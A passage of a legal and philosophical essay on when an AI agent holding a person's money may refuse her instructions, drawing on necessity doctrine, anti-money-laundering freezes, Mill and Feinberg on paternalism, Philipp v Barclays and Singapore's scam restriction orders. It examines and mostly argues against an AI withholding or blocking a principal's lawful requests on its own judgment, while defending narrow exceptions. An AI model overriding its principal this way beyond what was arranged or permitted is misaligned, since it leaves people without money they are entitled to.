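Section 263 extends this rule to someone who acts to protect a third person. If an agent withholds an owner's money to save a stranger, the company behind it would owe the owner whatever the delay cost her, even if the agent was right. Although the stranger benefits, the cost at least falls on the company, which chose the policy.

It would be odd, however, if the company had to compensate the man with the gun safe. The Minnesota judges noted that in *Vincent* the dock owners' property had not threatened anyone, but in a case of withholding the owner's property usually does. *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights* (Cohan, 2007) quotes a similar exception from the Restatement's rule on entering land, under which the owner gets no compensation if his own wrongdoing or carelessness caused the threat. By analogy, a man who threatens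 to kill his brother would have to bear any loss from the agent's refusal himself.

Christie goes further and argues that nobody owes compensation for property sacrificed to save a life, unless the person who sacrificed it or the person saved was to blame for the danger. In *Mouse's Case* the judges said that if the storm alone caused the danger, everyone should bear his own loss. Christie points out that the Restatement's drafters cited no case in which a court had awarded compensation for property destroyed to save life.

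This rule is reasonable for passengers on a sinking ferry, who are all saved together. It would be harsh on a novelist if a company's AI agent mistook a page of her draft for a threat and withheld her savings over the weekend when she was due to pay for a house. Nobody was in danger. The mistake may still have been reasonable. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Guidance on answering the end-of-chapter problem questions*, which is for law students, suggests in its answer to one problem that an English court might allow the related plea of defence of another to someone who was reasonably mistaken about the threat. But excusing the company's mistake would leave the novelist with the loss. The company is better placed to bear it, because it can estimate how often its agent makes such errors and spread the cost across all its customers.

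If courts combined that rule with *Knighten*, the company would pay only when its agent withheld. Its legal department would advise it to release everything, whatever the danger. A legislature that wanted agents to act on threats could move some of the cost to the public, since the public benefits. Scoville cites a California statute that does this for people by allowing the state to indemnify citizens who suffer injury or loss while preventing a crime.

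### Withholding that the law requires

If a court orders a company to freeze an account, the company's AI custodian must withhold the money from the owner until the freeze is lifted, without having to judge how dangerous she is. It should first check that the order is genuine, because a forged one would be an easy way to cut someone off from her savings.

Banks must also freeze some money before a court is involved. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, as it stood in 2006, a bank that suspected a customer's money came from crime had to report this to the authorities and wait for their consent before moving it. If the authorities did not refuse within seven working days, the bank had to follow the customer's instructions. If they refused, it had to wait up to another 31 days, then pay unless a court had frozen the account. Meanwhile, bank staff could commit an offence by telling the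 customer anything likely to harm an investigation.

In September, Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, asked HSBC's private bank in London to send $28.8 million back to the Swiss bank it had come from two months earlier. HSBC refused, saying only that it was complying with its "UK statutory obligations", and reported its suspicions to the authorities. They consented to the transfer on 2 October, and HSBC sent the money the next day. HSBC had also delayed a payment of $7,282.50 that Shah owed a former employee, who told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Zimbabwe's central bank later seized his investments. Shah sued HSBC for more than $300 million, and the bank did not dispute that his money was legitimate.

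In the Court of Appeal, Longmore (2010), in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*, confirmed that a bank needs no reasonable grounds for suspecting that money is criminal. Someone at the bank need only think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is. But HSBC would have to prove at a trial that it had really held the suspicion, because accepting a statement from its solicitor would give every bank "carte blanche" to ignore its customers' instructions.

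Michael Wigley, who decided which suspicions HSBC reported to the authorities, doubted Shah's explanation for moving the money. He accepted at trial that Shah's account manager could have told him it was true. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*, Supperstone (2012) found that Wigley's suspicion was nevertheless honest, which was enough. The contract between a bank and its customer contains an unwritten term allowing the bank to refuse a suspicious payment until it has the authorities' consent. Shah would have lost anyway, because Supperstone attributed his losses mainly to concerns the central bank already had about him. HSBC's written terms excluding liability would not have protected it, because it offered no evidence that they were reasonable.

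Shah's barrister asked who should bear the loss when a bank's refusal harms an innocent customer. Supperstone found that framing unhelpful, but in practice the customer bears the loss, the opposite of the rule in *Vincent*. Judges have defended this partly because the interference is short. The customer usually waits about a week while an outside authority decides whether to consent. If the authority refuses, it can hold up the money for only 31 more days without going to court. An AI company that withheld on its own initiative would have none of these limits, so giving it the same protection would be hard to justify.

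Shah also argued that a suspicion generated by a computer program would not count, because no human being would hold it. Longmore thought the position "may be less clear in theory" but found it almost impossible to imagine a report without any human input. HSBC's solicitor said at least three people had been suspicious of each payment. A report without human input is much easier to imagine now, when an agent could flag a payment, write the report and freeze the account before a person had read anything. A careful company would have a person form a view of each case. Wigley's office did this with about 10,000 internal reports a year and passed on about 4,500.

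A further problem with the rule against tipping off is that users cannot tell whether an agent that refuses without giving a reason is following the rule or has malfunctioned.

### Three requests

A man writes to the AI agent holding his money that his neighbour "won't see Sunday" and asks for $600 in cash to buy a pistol from someone he has met online. The case for withholding is strongest here because he has named a victim and a time, the harm would be irreversible, and going without $600 for a few days would do him little harm by comparison. The agent should also call the police, but they may not reach him before he meets the seller.

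Even so, withholding money is a clumsy way to protect the neighbour. If the agent refuses only this request, the man can ask for $600 for rent ten minutes later and spend it on the pistol. To prevent that, the agent has to withhold all his money, which leaves him unable to buy food. The agent can reduce this harm by paying his landlord and grocer directly, and it can release the rest once the police have dealt with the threat. He may still borrow the money from a friend, in which case the agent has only delayed the purchase by a few hours.

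Another man asks for the password to his girlfriend's email account, which his agent saved when she once used his laptop. The agent should refuse because the account is hers and he has no claim to the password, regardless of what he might do with it. The agent is therefore not withholding anything he is entitled to. Likewise, the valet in Scottsdale should have refused the man who demanded a stranger's Porsche even if that man had been sober and polite.

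The case changes if the account belongs to the man. Suppose he pays for a phone plan in his own name, the agent holds the login, and the account page shows where each phone is. His girlfriend has moved out and taken her phone. He is entitled to the login, but she may be in danger if he gets it. If he has said that he means to find her and hurt her, the agent can refuse on grounds of necessity. If he has said nothing, he probably wants to query a bill. The agent then has no emergency to justify refusing, even if the circumstances might make a human custodian uneasy.

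The argument fails when the harm is lawful. Suppose a woman asks for $200,000 of her savings to buy the house next door, and mentions that she will then end the tenancy of a family with a sick child, as the law allows. The family may suffer far more than a drunk man who has to take a taxi home. But she is not planning a crime, and courts have been reluctant to treat ordinary hardship as an emergency. In a passage reprinted by CALI, the law professor Monica Eppinger describes a crowd who took groceries during the Great Depression. The court upheld their convictions even though they had been unable to plead "economic necessity". An agent can hardly use that defence to stop someone from buying a house when hungry people could not use it to justify taking food.

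Graziano's medieval landowner might have had to consider the family. But if everyone holds property for the good of the community, and custodians may enforce this, an agent could object to a long-haul flight or a donation to a political party it disapproves of. Ownership includes a right to do some kinds of harm, such as outbidding a rival for a house or taking customers from a competitor. Supporters of withholding should stop denying this and rely on necessity instead, which covers far fewer cases but doesn't require the agent to judge how people should spend their money.

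On that narrower ground, Ruth's agent has no reason to withhold her savings. If a fraudster is dictating her messages, he might later use the $84,000 to cheat other people, but nobody can say whom or when. In all three situations that could explain her request, Ruth is the person in immediate danger.

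## The case for withholding to protect the principal

Ruth let the agent hold her savings to keep them safe until she needed them. If a caller persuades her that the police want her money in a "secure" account, she may ask the agent to send it there for the same reason. An agent that complies follows her instruction but gives the caller her $84,000. People who favour withholding to protect the principal argue that a fiduciary's job is to serve the principal's interests, and that a request she makes while deceived, delirious or terrified may be very poor evidence of them.

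Most defenders of withholding would keep the money from Ruth only if something had gone wrong in how she made her decision. They don't claim to know better than she does how she should live, and they would let her spend the whole sum on a racehorse if she understood what she was doing.

### Obedience and loyalty

American agency law gives this argument some support but also counts against it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has a duty of loyalty to the principal (section 8.01) and a duty to follow the principal's lawful instructions (section 8.09). An agent usually fulfils both by obeying. Ruth's request is lawful but may ruin her, so the two duties seem to conflict.

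Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats loyalty as a guide to what an instruction means. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, without specifying the platform, goods or customers. The Restatement requires an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests holding AI agents to a duty of loyalty when they fill such gaps. He also suggests training them to be uncertain about their users' goals, since an uncertain agent is more likely to ask, although every question reduces the benefit of delegating.

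This covers much of Ruth's case. The agent can reasonably doubt that she wants her savings to go to a stranger, and can ask her. Kolt also discusses section 8.11, which requires an agent to give the principal facts she would want to have. Warning Ruth about a likely fraud would therefore be part of the agent's duty.

But once Ruth has heard all this and repeated her request, there is nothing left to interpret. Kolt cites the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's point that interpretation sometimes leads an agent to depart from explicit instructions. That makes sense when the principal doesn't know something. If a woman has told her agent to pay a builder on Friday and he goes bankrupt on Thursday, the agent should check with her before paying. If she says to pay him anyway, it should pay. Courts developed the duty of loyalty mainly to stop agents from exploiting the people they work for, so it would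 be strange if that duty gave an agent power over its principal, especially where the company behind the agent profits from keeping the principal's money.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, would let an AI system go further in rare cases. They borrow a story about two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards the downtown one, and the other drags him off it. London and Heidari think this is justified if all of the following are true:

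- The friend who interferes knows what the other would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
- The other is missing a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no way to tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
- The burden of the interference doesn't outweigh the risk to him.

Stopping the whole train would fail on the last point.

If a fraudster is dictating Ruth's messages, the agent can be confident that she doesn't want to give her savings to a thief and doesn't know she is about to. But it can warn her in a second, and by these conditions it should then leave the choice to her. Fraud victims, however, often don't believe such warnings. The man on the train stops being angry once his friend tells him where the train was going, but Ruth might go on believing the fraudster for weeks.

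Supporters of withholding could say that a warning Ruth doesn't believe hasn't informed her. This is plausible when a skilled liar has prepared someone for exactly that warning. But it also lets an agent treat every disagreement as ignorance. If Ruth replies that the account belongs to the landlady of her new flat, the agent could take this as a sign that the fraudster has coached her well, and nothing she said would get her money back.

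### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's patient

John Stuart Mill opposed nearly all interference with adults for their own good, but he allowed it in a case like the one on the platform. In *On Liberty* (1859), he describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill says anyone may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

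The bridge in this example is certain to be unsafe. Mill adds that if there is only a danger of harm, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Ruth's agent has only a suspicion, so Mill would normally have it warn her and then do as she asks. His exception for excitement fits a fraud victim well, since fraudsters keep people frightened and in a hurry. But it fits a woman packing a bag to get away from her son equally well, even though she may be thinking more clearly than she has for months.

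The American philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's exceptions into a general principle, which he called soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under this principle, the state may stop someone from harming himself only if his conduct is substantially involuntary, or if the state needs to interfere briefly to find out whether his conduct is voluntary. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which would let the state override voluntary choices for a person's own good.

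In a 1971 essay, Feinberg imagined a patient who asks for a drug and is told by his doctor that it will harm him. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, the two disagree about a fact, and Feinberg would let the state rely on the medical evidence. If the patient says he wants the harm, the wish is so odd that the state may check whether he is in his right mind. If he says he expects the pleasure to be worth the harm, and he has thought about it and means it, a soft paternalist has to let him have the drug.

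A man sending money to a woman he has met online may be like the patient who thinks the drug is harmless. He agrees that it would be foolish to pay a swindler but denies that she is one. If he is wrong, withholding the money serves his own aims. But suppose he tells his agent that he knows she is probably lying, that he has been lonely for ten years, and that he would rather lose the money than the conversations. The agent can then no longer say that he is deceived, and could withhold the money only by deciding that his reason is a bad one.

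Feinberg's allowance for temporary interference is the most useful part of his principle for an AI custodian, which seldom knows whether a request is voluntary. It supports a delay while somebody checks, much like the temporary holds that American brokers may place on suspicious withdrawals. It doesn't support keeping the money once the person checking has found nothing wrong.

Temporarily withholding something is easiest to defend when it could be used to cause irreversible harm. Suppose a man who has been writing about killing himself asks an AI custodian at two in the morning for the code to his pill cabinet. He may die if the custodian gives him the code and he meant what he wrote, whereas if he only wanted aspirin, withholding the code until someone has spoken to him gives him a bad night. But the custodian must know which pills are in the cabinet, because a delay could kill a man who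 needs his heart medication.

Sarah Conly also defends hard paternalism. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people are so bad at choosing the means to their own ends that the law may sometimes force better choices on them. Even if she is right about laws, her argument applies poorly to a private custodian. A legislature debates a restriction in public, applies it to everyone and can repeal it. An agent that stops one woman from buying a racehorse does none of this. Mill thought the strongest argument against interfering in people's personal lives was that outsiders would probably do it "wrongly, and in the wrong place", and an agent that knows its user mostly through payments and emails is an outsider in many ways.

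### People who cannot decide

The case for withholding is much stronger when the principal is temporarily unable to decide anything. A man in hospital with a high fever tells his agent to send his savings to a nurse, whom he takes for his dead wife. No one could reasonably call this his choice. If the agent waits until the fever passes, the man will be grateful, and the nurse will have lost nothing that belonged to her.

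English law approached such cases through necessity, which can excuse an act done to benefit the person it affects as well as one done to benefit somebody else. The leading case is *Re F*, reported in 1990. F was a 36-year-old woman with a severe mental disability who lived in a hospital and had begun a sexual relationship with another patient. Her mother and doctors wanted her sterilised because they thought a pregnancy would be disastrous for her. F could not consent, and at that time no relative or court could consent for an adult. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declared that the operation would be lawful because it was in her best interests.

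Lord Goff set two requirements for acting on someone's behalf out of necessity. It must be impracticable to communicate with the person, and the act must be one that a reasonable person would do in their best interests. He also excluded "officious" intervention, which means stepping in when a more appropriate person is available and willing to act, or against the known wishes of the person concerned, so far as they can form them rationally. The man with the fever can speak, but he cannot form a rational wish about the nurse, so these rules would allow his agent to wait. But the agent would have to leave the matter to his daughter if she held a power of attorney and could be at the hospital in an hour.

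Goff compared this principle with an older one from Roman law, *negotiorum gestio*, under which a man could look after the affairs of an absent neighbour. The *Draft Common Frame of Reference* (2009), written by European legal scholars, sets out a modern version called "benevolent intervention in another's affairs". Someone who intervenes needs a reasonable ground, and he has none if he passed up a reasonable chance to find out what the person he is helping wanted, or if he should have known that she would object. Afterwards he must account to her and hand over whatever he has obtained.

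These rules suit a custodian whose principal is silent. If Ruth were unconscious after an accident, her agent could keep paying her rent. But the rules do little to justify withholding from Ruth when she is writing to the agent every two minutes to say what she wants.

Misspelt messages are also poor evidence that she can't decide. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions until someone proves otherwise, and an unwise decision isn't enough to prove that she can't. In American agency law, a principal's incapacity can even reduce what an agent may do. Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, an agent's authority to do something ends once it has notice that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to do it herself, unless she has signed a durable power of attorney. An agent whose authority had ended this way would be holding money it had no authority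 to spend, and would need instructions from a guardian or a court.

American lawyers have the most practical guidance, because their clients sometimes become confused partway through a case. Under rule 1.14 of the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, a lawyer should keep the relationship with such a client as normal as possible. The lawyer may take protective action if the client has diminished capacity, is at risk of substantial harm and cannot adequately look after her own interests. The official comments list factors to consider, including whether the client can explain her reasoning and understands the consequences, whether her state of mind varies, and whether the decision fits her lifelong values.

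Ruth's agent has useful evidence on the last of these. Two years of payments might show that she has never sent a stranger more than $200. It has less evidence about her state of mind. A lawyer could judge that by meeting her, or at least by phoning and listening for someone prompting her in the background.

The comments suggest fairly mild protective actions, such as giving the client time to reconsider, consulting her family or calling an adult protection agency. In serious cases a lawyer may ask a court to appoint a guardian. The list doesn't include keeping the client's money, and under rule 1.15 a lawyer must promptly deliver any property the client is entitled to receive. Even a professional who has known a confused client for years is expected to involve someone else before blocking her access to her savings. The lawyer must choose that person carefully, since a relative may be the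 source of the danger, as Ruth's son may be.

### Deceived adults in the English courts

A fraud victim is usually able to manage her own affairs but has believed a lie, and English courts treat her very differently from a patient like F. In 2018 a fraudster persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that he was working with the authorities to protect their savings. On his advice she instructed Barclays to send £700,000, in two payments, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She lost the money and sued the bank, arguing that any careful banker would have suspected fraud and held the payments back.

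In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt rejected that argument for a unanimous Supreme Court. A bank has a strict duty to carry out its customer's valid instructions, whether or not the payment is wise. Philipp had relied on earlier cases in which banks should have refused to pay because a director was using his authority to steal from the company. Leggatt explained that the banks in those cases had reason to doubt that the instruction came from their customer. Philipp had given the instruction herself, and a stranger's lies did not make it invalid. The court let her pursue only a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

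This case is the strongest authority against withholding to protect a deceived principal. Leggatt treated a bank that makes a payment as the customer's agent, but still found that its duty of care was to carry out her instructions properly, not to question them. He made an exception for customers who lack mental capacity: a bank with good reason to think that a customer can no longer manage her account may have to refuse, as a Singapore court had already held. The law therefore treats people who can't decide differently from people who decide on false information, whereas Feinberg would protect both.

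Under the ruling, a bank and its customer can still agree on different terms, and Leggatt left the question of who should bear such losses to Parliament and the regulators. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud for up to £85,000. A firm that has to cover the loss has a good reason to resist a suspicious payment, even when the customer insists on it.

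A trustee has to look after property for someone else's benefit, but cannot keep it from an adult who is fully entitled to it. This weakens the argument an AI company might make that its agent is more like a trustee than a bank. Richard Wright left some East India stock to trustees for his great-nephew, Daniel Vautier, with instructions to let the dividends build up until Vautier was 25. Vautier asked for everything when he turned 21. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841) the court told the trustees to give it to him, because no one else had any interest in it. Neither the will nor the trustees' duty to act for his benefit gave them the right to make him wait.

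American courts are more willing to make an heir wait. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), a Massachusetts court refused to let a son have the last part of his inheritance before he was 30, the age his father had chosen. The case supports a custodian who withholds money only if someone entitled to set conditions has set them. Ruth earned the $84,000 herself and set no conditions on it, so she has a stronger claim to immediate access than either heir had.

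### Singapore's restriction orders

In January 2025 Singapore's parliament took the step that English judges had left to legislators. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025), a minister of state for home affairs, described a 64-year-old woman who fell in love online with a man who said he worked on an oil rig. Over about two years she sent him roughly S$400,000 for equipment and wages, while her family and the police tried to convince her that he was a fraud. A 33-year-old man who put S$200,000 into a fake investment still did not believe it was a scam after his banks and the police spoke to him, and he then tried to borrow more from his parents. Sun said that neither the police nor the banks had legal power to stop such payments.

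The Protection from Scams Act 2025 gave the police that power from 1 July. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), an officer may issue a *restriction order* if he reasonably believes that someone will give money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect her. He must first try every other way of convincing her. The order normally goes to Singapore's seven major retail banks. It stops her transfers, cash withdrawals and credit, but she can apply to the police for money to live on and pay bills.

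An order lasts for up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, for a total of about six months. Closing the debate, Sun said that a director of the police's commercial crime department, or a deputy in the director's absence, would approve each order. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who heads the organisation that issued the order. There is no hearing before a judge, and the Commissioner's decision is final. The order stays in place during the appeal.

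The Act applies to competent adults and does not depend on showing that they are ill. It is still soft paternalism, because the person must be about to pay a scammer, which she would not want to do if she knew the truth. Sun also set a limit, saying that the government "cannot handhold the victim indefinitely" and that if she still wants to pay after six months, the responsibility is hers. A strict soft paternalist might find this puzzling, since she is as deceived on the last day of the order as she was on the first. Sun's reason was practical, the police time required. A better reason is that after six months of evidence and argument, a persistent belief begins to look like a decision, and the police have had every chance to show her that it is false.

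About nine in ten people who answered the government's public consultation supported the plan. Others objected that it would intrude on personal autonomy. The opposition politician Hazel Poa supported the bill but worried about property rights. *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa* (Poa, 2025) proposed letting people opt out if they asked in person, waited 30 days and went to counselling. Sun answered that the orders were already temporary and a last resort. That doesn't fully answer the proposal, because someone who opts out calmly after a month's wait and counselling has made as informed a choice as most people make about their money.

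The police have used the power less than Sun expected. She had predicted five to ten orders a month, which would have produced between 37 and 75 in the seven and a half months to 15 February 2026. Shanmugam (2026) reported 12 in *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*. The police had lifted one because the person no longer seemed likely to pay the scammer, two had reached the maximum duration, and nine remained in force. This appears to be the latest published count.

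It would be better to compare the twelve orders with the number of people whom the police reached in time and failed to convince than with the total number of scams. Sun said in 2025 that the police did not keep track of how many such people there were. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) counts 16,821 scams in the first half of 2026, and in about four-fifths of them the victims made the transfers themselves. Most of those victims could never have been candidates for an order, because the median loss was S$1,350 and many victims learn about the fraud only after the money has gone.

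The count of orders shows that the police have not been freezing people's accounts on a large scale, but it can't show whether they were being careful, found out too late or seldom needed an order because warnings worked. There is some evidence that warnings worked. The police say that they and their partners prevented at least S$127.1 million in losses in the first half of 2026 by contacting victims during a scam. Losses that didn't happen can only be estimated, but the figure suggests that persuasion protects far more money than a dozen orders could.

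The count is even weaker evidence of whether the orders work. Fintech News Singapore reported that the police had issued two by 21 August 2025. An order that had reached the 180-day maximum by mid-February must have started by about 19 August, so the two that did were almost certainly the first two. If so, in the only cases old enough to reach the maximum, the police were still not satisfied after nearly six months that the victim was safe. Nobody has published what those two people did with their money afterwards. Shanmugam's figures also leave out appeals, so they don't show how often the police were wrong.

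The orders are also blunt. Ten of the twelve people had to ask the police for money for daily expenses, though all ten received it. The banks said that letting regular bills through or limiting transfers would require major changes to their systems, and Shanmugam's ministry decided not to make this a priority. An order also freezes joint accounts, so a husband may have to ask for access to money that is partly his. An AI custodian could do better. It already pays Ruth's bills, and it could keep paying them and give her a few hundred dollars a week while holding back one large transfer.

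In September 2026 Singapore's parliament passed further powers against scams. AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) leaves the orders for victims almost unchanged and adds new ones against accounts that scammers use. The police can have such an account disabled on suspicion alone, for up to 30 days with one extension. To stop a victim from spending her own money, they still need a reasonable belief and must first have tried persuasion. In line with Mill's priorities, Parliament requires more evidence before the police protect someone from herself than before they protect other people from her account.

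Questioning the principal may also fail to reveal a scam. Goh (2026), in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, told parliament that scammers coach victims on what to say to bank staff. In Singapore a police officer can visit the victim, bring along a sister she trusts and show her the evidence over several weeks. An AI company that withheld Ruth's savings on its agent's judgment alone would be using a power that Singapore gave to the police, not the banks, without any of the police's ways of finding out whether she was in danger. But its agent could report the suspected fraud, and an officer who spoke to Ruth alone, away from her phone and her son, might learn within an hour that she had found a flat.

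## The case for withholding only as the principal arranged beforehand

Hazel Poa wanted Singaporeans to be able to opt out of restriction orders. Supporters of advance arrangements go further and would have a custodian protect only people who have opted in. For example, a man who has lost too much money betting on football might tell the AI agent that holds his money not to give him more than $200 on any weekend before the end of the year, even if he begs. If he begs for $2,000 the next Saturday, the agent can refuse based only on his instruction and the date, without deciding whether gambling is bad for him or whether he is thinking clearly.

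Someone who withholds money to protect its owner usually has to judge that the owner is deceived, ill or frightened. If the owner arranged the withholding in advance, she has already made that judgement herself. She may also know her own weaknesses better than any custodian could.

By the same reasoning, a custodian has no power to withhold from people who have arranged nothing. Ruth never gave her agent an instruction like the gambler's, so the agent should return her savings when she asks. It can't assume that a careful woman of seventy-one would have wanted a limit, because it would again be relying on its own judgement.

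### The customer who gave up his keys

An arrangement can give a custodian a duty to withhold as well as permission. Lee Roger Chandler drank at a Black Angus restaurant in California at least once a week, and each time he gave his car keys to the bartender. One night in May 1986, the staff allegedly returned the keys when he was drunk. He collided on the Ventura Freeway with a car carrying Scott Williams, who was in a coma when his father sued on his behalf a year later.

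The restaurant had a strong defence because California's legislature had declared in 1978 that drinking alcohol, not serving it, is the legal cause of the injuries a drunk person inflicts. In *Williams v. Saga Enter., Inc*, Croskey thought this also protected attendants who merely return a drunk driver's keys. But the restaurant's night manager, Bob Nolan, had testified at Chandler's criminal trial that he and Chandler had discussed the keys, and that he would not have returned them if Chandler had been under the influence. He felt he owed Chandler this "as a friend, not only as the manager".

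Nolan never said why Chandler handed over the keys. Croskey thought a jury could infer an agreement that Nolan would keep them whenever Chandler was unfit to drive. If so, section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts might apply. It concerns someone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to do something for another person that he should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If he does it carelessly, he is liable for physical harm to the third person in any of these situations:

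- His carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- He had taken on a duty that the other person owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the other person or the third person relied on him.

Reliance most easily explains how a promise creates a duty. A man who trusts the bartender's promise to keep his keys can drive to the restaurant and order a fourth drink without worrying, when he might otherwise have taken a taxi. Nobody had relied on the valets in *Knighten*, who had a right to keep the car but no duty to do so.

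Croskey decided only that Williams could take his claim to trial. He also wrote that the staff's conduct on earlier evenings could not make the restaurant liable, so Williams had to show that the staff took the keys under an arrangement on the night of the accident. A company whose agent holds a written standing instruction would find it hard to deny that an arrangement was in force.

The case gives the gambler limited help. Section 324A covers only physical harm, so if the agent ignored his instruction and paid out the $2,000, the gambler would probably have to sue for breach of contract. Nolan, like the valets, already had a right to keep the keys because drunk driving is a crime. The arrangement added a duty to keep them. The gambler commits no crime by asking for his own money, so his arrangement would have to create both the right to withhold it and the duty to do so.

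American law makes that difficult. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody can make a legally binding promise to himself, because he can always release himself from it. A guest at a weight-loss camp can agree that the camp earns no fee if he leaves early, but he can't authorise the staff to keep him there when he asks to go. He also can't sue them afterwards for letting him out.

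Money is a more promising case than weight loss, because a principal can agree with someone else about when she will get it. Savers already open accounts that require ninety days' notice, and Lord Leggatt accepted in *Philipp* that a bank and its customer may vary the bank's usual duty to pay. If Ruth agreed to wait three days for large sums, she would be entitled to them only after three days. The company might still release the money as soon as she asked. If she then lost it and sued, the company would argue that she had agreed to the change, which is much the same defence that Schelling's camp has.

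### Which Ulysses to obey

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him however much he pleads. Philosophers call this *self-binding* or *precommitment*. Jon Elster explains in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) that people bind themselves against passion, against a change in their preferences and against inconsistency over time, as when someone plans to save but spends the money once payday arrives. They do it by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it or keeping themselves from learning about it.

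Pelc (2026) reports in *Ulysses Unbound* that he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The man at the mast is still their captain, and his order to untie him is more recent. People normally expect a later instruction to replace an earlier one, and no one can legally write a will that he cannot change.

Schelling reports that Elster sides with the self that plans ahead. On Monday the gambler thinks about Saturday and takes precautions, but by Saturday he thinks only about the match. Schelling was less sure. He noticed that he wrote about the difficulty of getting up only when he was awake, so the self who would rather stay in bed had no say. He also recalled a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab understands what is coming and begs them to stop. Schelling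 first thought the case was easy, since in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he wondered what thanks from a man no longer in pain would prove. He concluded that in some cases both selves may be authentic, and that choosing between them is a question of fairness.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, found a flaw in the argument that a person's earlier instructions can be enforced against his later self because the later self is somebody else. Derek Parfit had imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit great estates and fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her. Parfit thought she should refuse when he asks in middle age, because the man who could have released her from the promise no longer exists. But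 Parfit also held that nobody can bind another person by making a promise. If the older man is somebody else, the younger one gave away land that was never going to be his, and if they are the same man, he can release his wife.

We can better defend advance arrangements by treating the gambler as one person who has decided twice, and asking when he was better placed to decide. On Monday he had time to think and could remember a dozen bad Saturdays. By Saturday he had learned nothing new about gambling. His earlier choice would deserve much less weight if he needed the $2,000 for his daughter's operation, because he wasn't thinking of that when he made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* uses the term *precedent autonomy* for carrying out a decision that a patient made in anticipation of her present circumstances. An arrangement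 has little authority in circumstances its maker did not anticipate.

Being able to rely on one's own plans also has some value. *Contract & the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) describes how people build their own agency by treating their promises as binding, but also how a contract restricts someone whose views have deeply changed since she signed it. A delay before an arrangement can be cancelled largely respects both points. A craving seldom lasts a week, whereas the middle-aged Russian would still want his land back after that long. The agent therefore only has to wait, rather than work out which self is the real one.

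Some psychiatric patients already bind themselves in this way. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, explains that patients use these documents to consent in advance to compulsory admission or treatment in a crisis, and cannot revoke them during that crisis. A woman with bipolar disorder, for example, may know from experience that she gives away her savings when manic and refuses all help until they are gone.

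Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey of 932 people with the diagnosis, 77% of whom favoured such directives. Of the 565 who explained their view clearly enough to analyse, 463 were in favour, and 411 of those said that illness distorted their thinking. Another 65 rejected the idea, and 26 of them said that their thinking was still valid when they were unwell. The survey probably overstates support, because only about 6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed it and the question began with the statement that some people think such a directive is a good idea.

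Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, but according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study from the Netherlands, patients rarely complete them and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care based on one.

The comparison with psychiatry also shows that an AI custodian's arrangement should be modest. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that such contracts usually take effect while the patient is probably still legally competent, as the gambler certainly is on Saturday. In the Netherlands, a judge and a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case before doctors use a directive to treat someone against her will. An agent that withholds money without such a review should withhold less, and for a shorter time, than a system with judges could justify.

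### What happens when gamblers ban themselves

The best evidence on advance arrangements comes from gambling. In Britain, people can register with Gamstop, the national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, for six months, a year or five years, and licensed sites must then turn them away. Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people on its register in July, more than half of them for five years. In Germany, relatives and gambling companies can also request a ban, but players themselves made 96.8% of the 303,876 requests in 2024 (Meyer, 2025, *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany*).

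The effect of the bans is harder to establish. The research company Ipsos surveyed more than 4,650 Gamstop users for an evaluation published in 2024. According to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*, three in four no longer gambled online and 48% no longer gambled at all. But people tend to register when they have just resolved to stop, and some would have cut down anyway.

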